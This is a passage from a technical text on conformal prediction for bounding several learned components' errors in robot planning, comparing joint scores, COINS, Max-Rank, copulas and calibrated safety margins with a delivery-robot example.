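The simplest scales are each model's errors on its training data. Yu and colleagues use the largest training error for each agent at each time step. Because their robot's tasks have conditions that link different times, such as reaching a place within a certain period and staying there, they take the maximum over all N agents and all H steps at once. They assume that the robot's behaviour does not affect how the agents move.

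Errors on training data are usually too small, but if they are too small by the same factor for every component, the threshold q rises by that factor and the bounds are unchanged. If, for example, the pedestrian network has memorized much of its training data and the localization network has not, the pedestrian scale is too small relative to the localization scale. q then has to rise to compensate, which makes the localization bounds unnecessarily wide. Taking the largest error also allows a single odd recording to determine a scale. Using average errors from a separate pilot run would avoid both problems.

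Even scales that exactly match the typical errors are not always best. The previous section's example had scales of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 m for the largest error in a crossing. The best Bonferroni split there needed a total margin of 2.21 m. With a large calibration set, a joint score gives the following totals.

| Scales proportional to | Errors independent | Errors rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
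| Typical errors (0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | 2.33 m | 1.69 m |
| Best separate bounds (0.46, 0.46, 1.29) | 2.20 m | 1.93 m |

Dividing by typical errors gives all three components the same miss rate, as an equal split does. If the errors are independent, this joint score needs a larger margin than the best separate bounds. The engineers can prevent this by dividing by the best separate bounds instead. The union bound then implies that R exceeds 1 in at most 6% of crossings, so, apart from sampling error, q is at most 1 and no joint bound is wider than the corresponding separate one.

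But if the errors rise and fall together, these scales reduce the margin less than using typical errors as the scales, which would have brought it down to 1.69 m. The best scales depend on how the errors are related, and engineers usually do not know this beforehand, which is one reason to optimize the scales on recorded data.

### Optimizing the weights

Cleaveland and colleagues do this for a single predictor over H time steps. They multiply each error e_t by a weight w_t, which corresponds to 1/σ_t, and use the score max_t w_t e_t. (They call the weights α_t, but these are not miss rates.) Their method has three stages.

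1. Split the calibration trajectories into two sets.
2. On the first set, find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the (1 − δ) quantile of the score as small as possible.
3. Freeze the weights, compute the scores on the second set and take their conformal threshold C. The bound at step t is C/w_t.

The weights have to add up to a fixed number because otherwise setting them all to zero would be best. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that if no recorded error is zero, the best weights are all positive, so every bound is finite.

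Stage 2 is hard to compute directly because it contains both a maximum and a quantile. Describing the maximum exactly requires a yes-or-no variable for every trajectory and time step, to mark which step has the largest weighted error. Cleaveland and colleagues drop these variables and only require each trajectory's score to be at least as large as each of its weighted errors. This allows scores above the true maximum, but raising a score cannot lower the quantile, so the minimum quantile stays the same.

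The quantile is the solution of a small linear optimization problem. Replacing that problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy gives a linear complementarity program, for which solvers exist. Some of these conditions require the product of two non-negative variables to be zero. In a pedestrian example with 20 time steps and 50 trajectories in the first set, solving the program took about 0.2 seconds on average.

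Minimizing C strongly favours the smallest bounds, which is not quite what the delivery robot's planner needs. The bound at step t is b_t = C/w_t and the weights add up to 1, so the reciprocals 1/b_t add up to 1/C. Minimizing C therefore maximizes this sum, and shrinking a bound from 6 to 5 cm counts as much as shrinking another from 120 to 24 cm. This may suit a robot that replans often and mainly needs tight bounds for the next few steps, but it is less suitable for a planner whose margin is the plain sum of the bounds.

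The sum of the weights also depends on the units. If one component's error is in metres and another's in radians, switching from metres to centimetres changes which weights are best. Before applying the method to several components, engineers would have to express all the errors in the same unit, for instance by measuring how much each one reduces the clearance.

Yu and colleagues, whose score is modelled on this one, decided against optimizing the weights because the problem is nonconvex, so a solver may miss the best weights or take too long when there are many agents and time steps. That concern is fair, but they are wrong to say that the problem may have no solution. A best choice always exists because any non-negative weights that add up to 1 are allowed and the quantile changes continuously with the weights. In their comparison, they got similar bounds from training errors with less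 computation.

### Adding an offset instead of dividing by a scale

Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, replace the scales with offsets. Their method, Optimal Selection Conformal Prediction, uses the score

R = max (e_t − r_t), over all steps t,

where r_t is a provisional bound for step t. The score is the largest amount by which any error exceeds its provisional bound, and it is negative if the trajectory stays strictly within all of them. After calibration, the final bound at step t is r_t + q. The proof is the same as before, because the largest of the differences is at most q exactly when e_t ≤ r_t + q at every step.

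To find the provisional bounds, Pang and Margellos also split the recordings into two sets. On the first set, they look for the bounds with the smallest sum that contain the required number of complete trajectories. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers use 49 of their 99 crossings for this. The provisional bounds must contain ⌈0.94 × 50⌉ = 47 of them, so the engineers can leave out two. Each r_t is then the largest error at step t among the other 47, and the engineers need to find the pair whose removal reduces the sum of the bounds most. There are only 1,176 pairs to try here, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with larger sets.

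Pang and Margellos write the search as a mixed-integer linear program with one yes-or-no variable for each trajectory, and remove two groups of trajectories from it. A trajectory whose error is among the smallest 47 at every step never forces a bound to grow, so the program can always include it. If a trajectory's error exceeds the bound in a known acceptable solution at every step, including it would make the sum larger than in that solution, so the program can leave it out. They prove that removing both groups does not change the best bounds. In one of their examples, their program took about 0.1 seconds, while Cleaveland and colleagues' program took more than two and a half hours on average.

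The second set then determines q. If the provisional bounds fit the second set as well as the first, q is close to zero. If they fit the first set too closely, q is positive and widens every bound by the same number of centimetres. Pang and Margellos prove that, among regions of the same shape, their provisional bounds have the smallest possible average radius on the first set, and therefore the smallest sum. Minimizing this sum is closer to what the delivery robot's planner needs than minimizing a sum of reciprocals. The final bounds may not be the smallest possible, because q depends on new data.

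Adding a common offset widens small bounds proportionally more than large ones, whereas a common factor widens them all by the same proportion. Suppose the provisional bounds are 6 cm at step 1 and 120 cm at step 20, and the second set shows that the last one should be 6 cm wider. An offset of 6 cm would double the first bound, whereas a factor of 1.05 would add only 3 mm to it. The same offset q also cannot be added to both a distance and an angle, because their units differ. Pang and Margellos do not face this problem because they work with one kind of error at a time. For a robot with several components, the engineers could use the provisional bounds as scales, with the score max e_kt/r_kt. The final bounds would then be qr_kt, and q would be close to 1 if the two sets agreed.

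### One score for a whole procedure

A joint score can also cover several learned parts that run in sequence. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, study a four-legged robot that has to anticipate accidents, such as a loose ceiling fixture falling into its path. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, predicts what will happen and when. For the fixture, a motion model then turns this prediction into a path. Kim and colleagues calibrate the whole procedure at once by comparing the final predicted positions with where the objects really went, rather than bounding each model's error separately. They therefore need no record of the correct answer for the intermediate step, such as when the fixture would come loose.

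Their score is a normalized maximum over all objects, all prediction times, and all later times that each prediction covers. They compute the normalizing scales from training data and fix them before calibration. Because the maximum includes every prediction time, the guarantee also covers predictions made later in the same episode. If the delivery robot made a new pedestrian forecast before each of its 20 steps, there would be 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 forecast errors to bound. A union bound with equal miss rates would need at least 3,499 calibration crossings for the separate bounds to be finite, while a joint score would still need only 16.

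If a required prediction is missing, Kim and colleagues set the episode's score to infinity. A few such episodes only use up part of the permitted miss rate. But if six of 99 calibration crossings had a missing prediction, the 94th smallest score would be infinite and the planner would have to treat the whole floor as occupied. The guarantee covers only objects and times listed in advance, and it assumes that the robot does not influence how the objects move. In simulation, 99.3% of episodes were safe, compared with 43.3% for a safety filter that used only the obstacles' current positions.

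Jahanshahi and Chen also use one score for a whole run, the largest error of their state estimator, but without scaling the errors. Each error is the length of a vector that combines the position error with the errors in the rest of the state, so the choice of units has the same effect as a choice of scales. They note that a different sampling interval would require a new calibration. Any joint score also needs a new calibration when a time step, an object or a component is added, because the addition can raise the maximum and the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds.

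*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each robot in a target-tracking team one score for the whole mission. The score is based on the robot's tracking error relative to its own uncertainty estimate, and it equals the largest amount by which this relative error exceeds a nominal radius at any of the chosen times. If the score is below the calibrated margin, the target is inside the robot's uncertainty ellipse at all of these times. A claim that covers every robot then needs either a sum of the separate miss rates or a score that also takes the maximum over robots.

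## Joint calibration that keeps a separate threshold for each component

A normalized maximum multiplies every scale by the same threshold q, so one component with large errors relative to its scale can widen all the bounds. Suppose the delivery robot's camera loses track of its position in 7% of crossings, with errors about 20 times the localization scale, while the other two components rarely exceed four times theirs. With δ = 0.06, the threshold has to cover some of those crossings, so q is about 20. The pedestrian bounds also become about 20 times their scale, although nothing is wrong with the pedestrian forecasts. Separate bounds avoid this, but the union bound wastes part of the allowed miss rate when several components miss in the same crossing. Intermediate methods give each component its own threshold and still recover some or all of that waste.

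### A maximum over time, a union bound across components

The simplest compromise takes the normalized maximum only over time. Each team calibrates its own component's score, R_k = max_t e_kt/σ_kt, at α_k = 0.02. If the resulting threshold is q_k, the component's bound at step t is q_kσ_kt, which can grow over the horizon with σ_kt. The union bound adds only three miss rates instead of 60.

The teams can still use separate data, and each team needs at least 49 crossings to get a finite threshold. The scales only have to make different steps of the same component comparable, so nobody has to compare metres with radians.

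The gain depends on how the errors within each component are related. With exponential tails, the compromise reduces each bound from 6.9 to 3.9 times its scale if a component's 20 errors rise and fall together, but has no effect if they are independent. If the errors rise and fall together within each component but the components are independent of each other, a joint score over all components gives bounds barely below 3.9. The bounds fall to 2.8 only if the errors also rise and fall together across components.

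Closing the gap between 3.9 and 2.8 requires joint records, which are calibration episodes where the true value needed to score each component is known. Each such crossing has three errors, one per component, and each error is already the maximum over the 20 steps.

### Spending each exclusion on a new crossing

Calibrating at δ = 0.06 with n = 99 means excluding six of 100 crossings, counting the 99 recorded ones and the new one. An equal Bonferroni split excludes the two worst crossings for each of the three components. If the same two crossings are worst for all three, the split excludes only two distinct crossings, although δ allows six.

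COINS, the method of Li and colleagues, prevents this double payment. For the delivery robot, it works as follows.

1. Before looking at the calibration data, fix an order for the components and divide the budget of ⌊(n+1)δ⌋ = 6 exclusions among them, for instance two each.
2. Take the second-largest localization error among the 99 crossings as the localization bound. Remove the two crossings with the largest localization errors.
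3. Take the second-largest motion-model error among the remaining 97 crossings as the motion-model bound. Remove the two crossings with the largest motion-model errors.
4. Take the second-largest forecast error among the remaining 95 crossings as the pedestrian bound.

A component with no exclusions gets an infinite bound, so COINS needs at least one exclusion per component. For three components, this requires 49 joint records, the same number an equal Bonferroni split needs from each team. Treating all 60 errors as separate components would require 999 joint records, as with the union bound, so it makes sense to take each component's maximum over time first.

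If the crossings are exchangeable and no component has tied errors, the probability of any miss is exactly ⌊(n+1)δ⌋/(n+1), which is 0.06 here. Li and colleagues also prove that the bounds are never larger than those of the matching Bonferroni split. This holds here because each component's Bonferroni bound is the second-largest error among all 99 crossings, and removing crossings cannot raise the second-largest error.

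COINS can also gain from rounding. With 119 crossings, a miss rate of 0.02 corresponds to 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 exclusions per component. Bonferroni rounds this down to two, which gives six across the three components. COINS rounds only the common budget, 0.06 × 120 = 7.2, down to seven, and can give the seventh exclusion to the last component.

### From medical diagnosis to component errors

Li and colleagues developed COINS for successive predictions of a single outcome. In one of their examples, a doctor narrows down the possible skin diseases with a clinical examination and then, if necessary, a biopsy. Each stage produces a set of possible diagnoses, and δ limits the probability that at least one of these sets leaves out the true one. The delivery robot's components predict three different things, so we should check that the guarantee still holds for them.

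1. Add the new crossing to the 99 recorded ones and apply the removal steps to all 100, including a last removal for the pedestrian forecast. This removes exactly six crossings.
2. Which crossings go depends only on their errors, not on when they were recorded or which one is new. Since the 100 crossings are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be among the six. The new crossing is therefore among them with probability 0.06.
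3. As long as the new crossing survives, the steps remove the same recorded crossings as they would have without it. Its error for the next component is then among the two largest exactly when it exceeds the bound computed from the recorded crossings alone. So the steps remove the new crossing exactly when it has a miss.

The argument requires exchangeable crossings, score formulas that do not depend on the calibration data, and no ties. The scores can measure different quantities. The original theorem applies directly if we define the "outcome" of a crossing as the complete list of its true values and let each score use one part of the list.

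The theorem also lets engineers make some decisions during calibration. After removing the two worst crossings for localization, they may study everything about those two before deciding how to allocate the other four exclusions. If both also had very large forecast errors, for example, they might suspect that the misses coincide and adjust the allocation. They must not look at the surviving crossings. The guarantee still holds because, if the new crossing has survived so far, the removed crossings are the same with or without it, and if it hasn't survived, the miss has already happened.

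Li and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a method ignores the order of the calibration episodes and its sets only shrink from stage to stage. If its miss rate is exactly ⌊(n+1)δ⌋/(n+1) for all exchangeable data without repeated observations, the method amounts to removing ⌊(n+1)δ⌋ of the n+1 episodes. A normalized maximum fits this description because it removes the six crossings with the largest R. COINS and the joint score therefore remove the same number of crossings and differ only in which ones they remove. In statistical testing, Holm's 1979 procedure similarly uses earlier rejections to make later tests less strict. Li and colleagues credit Schrab and colleagues with independently developing the same kind of exclusion for sequences of test statistics.

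### The order of the components

The first component in the order gains nothing over Bonferroni, because no crossings have been removed yet. Later components gain more if the same crossings are the worst for several components. The earlier example has exponential errors with scales of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 m, and a large calibration set. If the errors rise and fall together, COINS with an equal split needs a total margin of 1.84 m with the pedestrian forecast last and 2.17 m with it first. An equal Bonferroni split needs 2.35 m, and a joint score with suitable scales needs 1.69 m. If the errors are independent, COINS saves only a centimetre or two over Bonferroni in either order.

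The component with the largest errors should therefore usually come last. As with a Bonferroni split, the engineers have to choose the order using earlier data or a held-out part of the calibration set, which is how Li and colleagues divide the budget.

The engineers can also reduce the effect of the order by letting the components take turns, since the theorem allows several stages to use the same score. They remove the worst remaining crossing for localization, then for the motion model, then for the forecast, and repeat the round once. Each component's final bound is its error on the last crossing removed for that component. This still removes six of the 100 crossings, so the miss rate is still exactly 0.06. With a large calibration set and errors that rise and fall together, the total margin approaches 1.69 m.

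### Calibrating the largest rank

Another way to treat the components equally is to replace their errors with ranks. *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps, given here for the robot.

1. For each component, rank the 99 crossings by error, from 1 for the smallest to 99 for the largest.
2. Give each crossing the largest of its three ranks.
3. Take the 94th smallest of these 99 largest ranks and call it r.
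4. For each component, use the error with rank r as the bound.

Ranks have no units, so a component's scale does not affect the result. A component with rare but enormous errors gets a large bound of its own and does not widen the other components' bounds.

The table compares the methods for 99 crossings and six exclusions. Each cell gives the ranks, counting from the largest error, of the bounds for localization, the motion model and the forecast. In the middle column, the same two crossings have the largest errors for both localization and the forecast, and no other crossing is among the largest errors for more than one component.

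| Method | All components rank the crossings in the same order | Localization and forecast share their two worst crossings | Worst crossings all different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 0.02 each | 2nd, 2nd, 2nd | 2nd, 2nd, 2nd | 2nd, 2nd, 2nd |
| COINS, two exclusions each | 2nd, 4th, 6th | 2nd, 2nd, 4th | 2nd, 2nd, 2nd |
| COINS, taking turns | 4th, 5th, 6th | 3rd, 2nd, 3rd | 2nd, 2nd, 2nd |
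| Largest rank | 6th, 6th, 6th | 3rd, 3rd, 3rd | 2nd, 2nd, 2nd |

If new crossings follow the pattern of the first column, the Bonferroni bounds miss in 2% of crossings and the other bounds miss in 6%. If the worst crossings are always different, all four methods give the same bounds, which miss in 6% of crossings.

The rank method is never more cautious than an equal Bonferroni split. Timans and colleagues show this for independent and positively dependent errors, but it holds in general. At most one recorded crossing per component can have an error above that component's Bonferroni bound, which makes at most three crossings in total, and the rank method allows five.

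### Its root in permutation tests

Timans and colleagues trace the idea to two procedures that Westfall and Young published in 1993 for testing many hypotheses on the same data. Suppose a drug trial measures 50 substances in each patient's blood and compares patients who took the drug with those who did not. With 50 tests at the 5% level, some differences will probably look significant by chance.

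Westfall and Young's "max-T" procedure shuffles the labels "drug" and "no drug" among the patients many times. After each shuffle, the researchers recompute all 50 test statistics and record only the largest. They call an observed difference significant if its statistic exceeds, say, 95% of these recorded maxima. Each patient's 50 measurements stay together during the shuffling, which preserves the dependence between them. If the substances tend to vary together, the maxima are smaller, so the test is less strict than with a Bonferroni correction.

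This works well only if the statistics are comparable, so Westfall and Young's "min-P" procedure first turns each statistic into a p-value, the probability of a value at least as extreme if the drug had no effect. It then records the smallest p-value after each shuffle.

In conformal prediction, the calibration episodes take the place of the shuffles. Using the maximum error corresponds to max-T, and Timans and colleagues observe that several conformal papers had done this without recognizing the connection. Using the largest rank corresponds to min-P, because a high rank among the calibration errors means a low p-value.

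### What the rank method guarantees

Timans and colleagues state that their method controls the probability of any miss. Their proof of this joint claim treats the recorded distribution of ranks as the true one, "ignoring any finite-sample correction". A second proof applies to finite samples, but it shows only that each component's bound holds on its own with probability at least 1 − δ, which guarantees little about all three together. In their simulations, the method produced too many misses when there were few episodes relative to the number of components. They suggest roughly 100 episodes per component if the errors are independent.

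A small example shows that the joint claim can fail. Let δ = 0.05 with 99 crossings, and suppose the worst crossings for the three components are always different. Three crossings then have a largest rank of 99, three have 98, and the other 93 have at most 97. The 95th smallest of these largest ranks is 98, so each component's bound is its second-largest error. Each component misses with probability 0.02 and no two miss together, so the total miss probability is 0.06, which exceeds δ. COINS would allow five exclusions, and its miss rate would be exactly 0.05.

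The rank method goes wrong here because the 99 crossings are ranked only against each other, without the new one, so the largest rank is not a fixed formula that treats all 100 crossings alike. But the same counting argument that supports COINS limits the damage. With δ = 0.06, suppose the bounds come out at the jth largest error for each component, and the new crossing has a miss. Add it to the list and mark every crossing that is now among the j worst for at least one component. The marked crossings are

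- the new crossing;
- at most five recorded crossings with an error above one of the bounds, since step 3 allows no more;
- at most two recorded crossings that lie exactly on a bound, because the new crossing has taken the jth place or better for at least one of the three components.

That makes at most eight. We then mark crossings in the same way, using the largest j that gives at most eight marks. This rule treats all 100 crossings alike, so it marks the new crossing with probability at most 0.08. Every miss is a marked crossing, so the miss rate is also at most 0.08.

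For K components, the general limit is (⌊(n+1)δ⌋ + K − 1)/(n+1). It exceeds the target by at most (K − 1)/(n+1), which is below one percentage point with 100 episodes per component. The engineers can remove this excess by giving up K − 1 exclusions. With 99 crossings and δ = 0.06, they would use the 96th smallest of the largest ranks instead of the 94th. The bounds in the first column of the table would then be the 4th-largest errors instead of the 6th-largest, and the last column would not change. COINS with turns seems the better choice for small calibration sets, because its miss rate is exact and it gives tighter bounds than this corrected version when all the components rank the crossings in the same order.

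### Copulas

A copula describes how several quantities depend on each other, separately from how each one is distributed. Let F_k(b) be the probability that component k's error is at most b. Sklar's theorem states that some function C, the copula, satisfies

P(all errors within their bounds) = C(F₁(b₁), …, F_K(b_K)).

If the engineers knew C, they could choose any bounds for which the right-hand side is at least 1 − δ.

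*Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2024) applies this to forecasts over several time steps. The method uses one calibration set to estimate the error distribution at each step and a second to calibrate the copula, then searches for bounds that hold at all steps together. Sun and Yu prove a finite-sample guarantee and report much tighter regions than with a Bonferroni correction, though their method requires the additional calibration set.

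Copula methods are closely related to the rank method. The simplest estimate of C is the share of recorded crossings in which every component's rank is below a given level. If all components use the same level, this is the share of crossings whose largest rank is below it, so the bounds match those of the rank method apart from small-sample corrections. Taking the ranks from a separate set of crossings, as Sun and Yu's two calibration sets allow, also restores the guarantee. The formula for the largest rank then doesn't depend on the remaining crossings, so the engineers can calibrate the largest rank like any other score. But 99 crossings are too few for this. If 49 are used for the ranks and 50 for the calibration, and the components usually have their worst errors on different crossings, the threshold will often lie beyond the largest of the 49 errors, which makes the bounds infinite.

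Engineers with little data could instead assume a formula for C. Timans and colleagues include one such method in their comparison. It uses the Gumbel copula, which has a single parameter θ that equals 1 when errors are independent and increases as they become more dependent. The method allows each of K components a miss rate of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K^(1/θ)). For three components and δ = 0.06, this is 2.0% at θ = 1 and 3.5% at θ = 2. If the errors do not follow a Gumbel copula, or the estimate of θ is too high, the total miss rate can exceed 6%.

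### Subtracting the overlap between pairs

Sometimes the thresholds are already fixed, for example because different manufacturers supply the components. The engineers can then keep the bounds and try to prove a smaller total miss rate. For that, they need to know how often two components miss in the same crossing.

For two components, the calculation is exact. The probability of any miss is the sum of the two miss rates minus the probability that both miss. For three, let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the misses of localization, the motion model and the forecast. Count the crossings in which M₁ happens, then add those with M₂ but not M₁, and finally those with M₃ but neither of the others. The last group is no larger than the crossings with M₃ but not M₁, so

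P(any miss) ≤ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + P(M₃) − P(M₁ and M₂) − P(M₁ and M₃).

This is an instance of Hunter's bound. With three miss rates of 0.02 and overlaps of 0.01 on the two pairs, the probability that at least one component misses is at most 0.04 instead of 0.06. For K components, we can subtract K − 1 overlaps if the chosen pairs link all the components without forming a loop. The bound is tightest when these pairs have the largest total overlap.

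Suppose the motion model and the forecast also miss together in 1% of crossings. Subtracting this third overlap as well would give 0.03, which is correct only if the three overlaps fall in different crossings. If instead all three components miss together in 1% of crossings and each misses alone in a separate 1%, every miss rate is still 0.02 and every overlap 0.01, but 4% of crossings contain a miss. Pairwise overlaps do not distinguish these cases, so 0.04 is the smallest upper bound that can be proved from them.

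*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026; not the Li who is first author of the COINS paper) applies this reasoning to agents built from language models. The agents first classify network traffic as harmless or as some type of attack, then identify the attack's variant. Each step produces a conformal set of possible answers, and the operator wants to limit the probability that either set leaves out the correct one.

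For two steps, Li writes the overlap between the misses in terms of their correlation ρ and subtracts ρ√(α₁(1−α₁)α₂(1−α₂)) from the sum of the miss rates. With two miss rates of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.30, the average in Li's tests, the total falls from 0.10 to about 0.086. Li presents this as an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the measured correlation may be too high. For three or more steps, Li shows that subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a lower limit on the total miss rate, not an upper one, and proposes Hunter's bound instead.

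Hunter's bound gives a guarantee only if the engineers use data to set limits on the overlaps. Li uses an audit, a fresh sample of episodes that records whether each step missed, and computes from it a lower confidence limit for each overlap and an upper one for each miss rate. The upper limits are necessary because a conformal miss rate is an average over calibration sets, while the audit concerns the one set of thresholds in use. The limits hold for all pairs at once, so the engineers may choose which overlaps to subtract after seeing the audit.

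Joint misses are rare, so this takes a lot of data. The lower limit on an overlap stays at zero until the audit contains a joint miss. If the true overlap is 0.01, the engineers need 299 crossings for a 95% chance of seeing one. Li proves that any valid method needs a sample size roughly inversely proportional to the overlap.

Even 1,000 crossings would not be enough for the delivery robot. If each component missed in exactly 2% of them, upper limits that hold for all three with 95% confidence would be just over 3% each, or more than 9% in total. Subtracting two overlaps of 1% would still leave more than 7%, which is worse than the original 6%.

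Directly counting the crossings with any miss is much more efficient. If 40 of the 1,000 crossings contained a miss, the upper 95% confidence limit on the total miss rate would be about 5.2%. Li found a similar difference for the security agents. With a large enough audit, a direct count gave a limit 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni's, while the limit based on overlaps was 0.6% tighter on average. With a smaller audit, even the direct count was worse than Bonferroni.

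The pairwise correction is therefore mainly useful when no records cover all the components at once but some cover two at a time. If every step's scores are available for the same episodes, Li recommends calibrating their joint maximum instead.

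## The case for calibrating the combined safety margin

The methods so far all bound each component's error, but the delivery robot's planner uses only the sum of those bounds, which it keeps as its safety margin. The engineers could calibrate that margin directly by measuring how far the true distance to the pedestrian falls short of the planned distance, whichever component caused the shortfall.

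### Three errors that rarely peak together

Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the components of the three errors along the line between the robot and the pedestrian. Each is positive if it makes the true distance shorter than planned and negative if it makes the distance longer. Components at right angles to the line hardly change the distance, so the true distance is shorter than planned by roughly e₁ + e₂ + e₃. If some errors affect the distance more than others, this difference is a weighted sum of the three.

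Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. With δ = 0.06 and a large calibration set, the methods need the following margins.

- Separate bounds with a miss rate of 0.02 each lie 2.05 standard deviations above zero. Three of them add up to 0.62 m.
- A joint maximum requires all three errors to stay below a common threshold with probability 0.94. Each must then do so with probability 0.94^(1/3) ≈ 0.98, which again takes almost 2.05 standard deviations, or 0.61 m in total.
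- The sum has a standard deviation of √3 × 0.1 = 0.173 m, because independent errors partly cancel. It exceeds 1.55 of its own standard deviations in 6% of crossings, so the margin is 0.27 m.

If the three errors are always equal, they never cancel, and the sum and the joint maximum need the same margin.

| What the engineers calibrate | Errors independent | Errors always equal |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate bounds | 0.62 m | 0.62 m |
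| Joint maximum | 0.61 m | 0.47 m |
| Sum | 0.27 m | 0.47 m |

When the errors are independent, replacing the union bound with a joint maximum reduces the margin by less than a centimetre, and replacing the maximum with the sum reduces it by another 34 cm. So the choice of score can matter much more than whether the engineers use the union bound.

If three errors have separate limits, the planner has to prepare for all three reaching their limits at once, which almost never happens when the errors are independent. With a margin of 0.62 m, the sum of the errors would exceed the margin in about two of 10,000 crossings, although the operator allows 600. The difference between the margins required by separate limits and by a calibrated sum grows with the number of components. Ten such errors would need 2.5 m with separate limits and 0.49 m with a calibrated sum.

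Cancellation explains only part of this. The errors in the earlier exponential example are never negative, so they cannot cancel. When they are independent, the required margin is 2.21 m with the best separate bounds and 2.20 m with a joint score, but only 1.36 m when their sum is calibrated, because large errors seldom coincide. If the errors rise and fall together, the sum needs 1.69 m, the same as the joint score with suitable scales. Such dependence reduces the margin for a joint maximum but increases it for a sum.

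Even so, calibrating the sum never gives a larger margin than calibrating the joint maximum on the same recordings. In at least 94 of the 99 crossings, every error is within its joint bound, so the sum of the errors is at most the sum of the bounds. The 94th smallest sum of errors is therefore also at most the sum of the bounds.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) explains in general how the choice of score determines the shape of the uncertainty set. The score does not have to be symmetric or behave like a metric, as long as the engineers fix it before calibration. They can therefore use a score that ignores errors that only lengthen the distance.

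### Scoring a whole crossing

Let D_t be the planned distance at step t and d_t the true distance. The engineers can score each crossing by its largest shortfall, max_t (D_t − d_t), and take the 94th smallest score as q. If the planner keeps D_t above c + q at every step, the true distance stays above c throughout the crossing with probability at least 0.94. The score adds up the errors within a step but takes the maximum over steps because the robot has to be safe at every step.

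The components no longer need scales, because the geometry converts every error into metres. For example, a heading error of one degree moves a point 5 m ahead by about 9 cm. Scales for the time steps are still useful, as they are in a joint score.

A score can also compare only the closest approaches, using min_t D_t − min_t d_t. Suppose the plan brings the robot within 1.5 m of the pedestrian at step 8 and 6 m away by step 20. If the pedestrian is 2 m closer than forecast at step 20, the two are still 4 m apart. The largest shortfall is 2 m, but the closest approach may be exactly as planned. This score never exceeds the largest shortfall, but which errors it counts depends heavily on the plan.

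Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, compared a score of this kind with bounds on the predicted states. They write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions over time. STL also assigns each trajectory a margin, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement. For the requirement that an aircraft stay above 750 m for the next 200 time steps, the margin is its lowest altitude minus 750 m. Their direct method calibrates the difference between the predicted and actual margins. Their indirect method uses the union bound to limit the prediction error at every step, then finds the worst margin these limits allow.

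They tested both on a simulated F-16 with δ = 0.05 and 5,680 calibration flights. The direct bound held in 96 of 100 test flights. Whenever either method predicted that the aircraft would stay high enough, it did, but the indirect method estimated smaller margins. To give finite bounds over 200 steps, the indirect method needs at least 3,999 calibration flights, whereas the direct method needs at least 19. They therefore tested only the direct method on a simulated car, which had only 200 calibration runs.

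Their comparison does not separate the caution added by the union bound from the caution added by bounding every step. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* by replacing the union bound in the indirect method with a normalized maximum. One version takes the maximum over errors in the predicted states, and the other takes it over errors in each condition's margin. On simulated drone swarms, both were still more cautious than the direct method. In one test with a target of 70%, the direct bounds held in 69% to 87% of the test flights, depending on the predictor, while both indirect versions held in every flight. All the methods included an allowance for differences between the calibration and test flights. The version based on predicted states also took about 70 times as long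 as the direct method at runtime, because it had to search for the worst case.

Too much caution can leave a planner with no allowed trajectory. In a collision-avoidance experiment in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026), methods that score the safety constraint itself still found efficient routes around an obstacle when the constraint required a minimum distance, but two of the methods they were compared with ruled out every trajectory.

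### Certifying the trajectory that a car selects

Many planners generate several trajectories and select one. A planner that favors large predicted clearance tends to select trajectories whose clearance the predictor overestimates. A bound that holds for 94% of all candidate trajectories may therefore fail more often for the selected ones.

In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) deal with this by calibrating after the selection.

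1. The planner generates 15 candidate trajectories for the next four seconds and selects one, using only what the car knows at that moment.
2. The method computes a predicted clearance m for the selected trajectory.
3. The score is m minus the actual clearance, which the method computes afterwards from where the other road users really went.
4. The calibration scores give a correction q in the usual way. For a new drive, m − q is a lower bound on the clearance that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

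The deterministic half of the proof treats each road user as a rectangle and measures the gap between two rectangles along the car's length and along its width. The larger of these gaps never exceeds the true distance. Chang and Ahmed replace this maximum with a smooth function that never exceeds it, so a lower bound on the smooth function is also a lower bound on the true distance.

The statistical half works only if the engineers fix the procedure before calibration and don't change it afterwards. The procedure includes how the car generates candidates, predicts traffic and ranks the results, and what it does when no candidate is acceptable. If the engineers adjusted the ranking after seeing the calibration scores, those scores would come from a different procedure than the one the car uses on the road. The predictor still does not have to be accurate.

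Chang and Ahmed tested two ways of computing m. One uses a single predicted future. The other samples many futures and averages the clearance over the worst of them, a measure called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). They took one planning decision from each of 300 recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and used half the drives for calibration and half for testing. The table gives their results for a single future and for the worst tenth of the sampled futures. A trajectory counts as certified if m − q is not negative.

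| Basis of m | δ | Correction q | Bound held | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single future | 0.10 | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Worst tenth | 0.10 | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Single future | 0.05 | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| Worst tenth | 0.05 | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

The 3 cm correction adds to the margin already created by averaging over the worst futures, which lowers m. The share of certified trajectories is therefore a fairer comparison than q, and the CVaR version certified far more trajectories at both levels. At δ = 0.10, it certified a trajectory that overlapped with another road user in three of the 150 test drives, compared with one for the single-future version. Both results are well within the guarantee, which limits the share of all drives that end in a false certificate, but not the share of certified trajectories that turn out to be unsafe.

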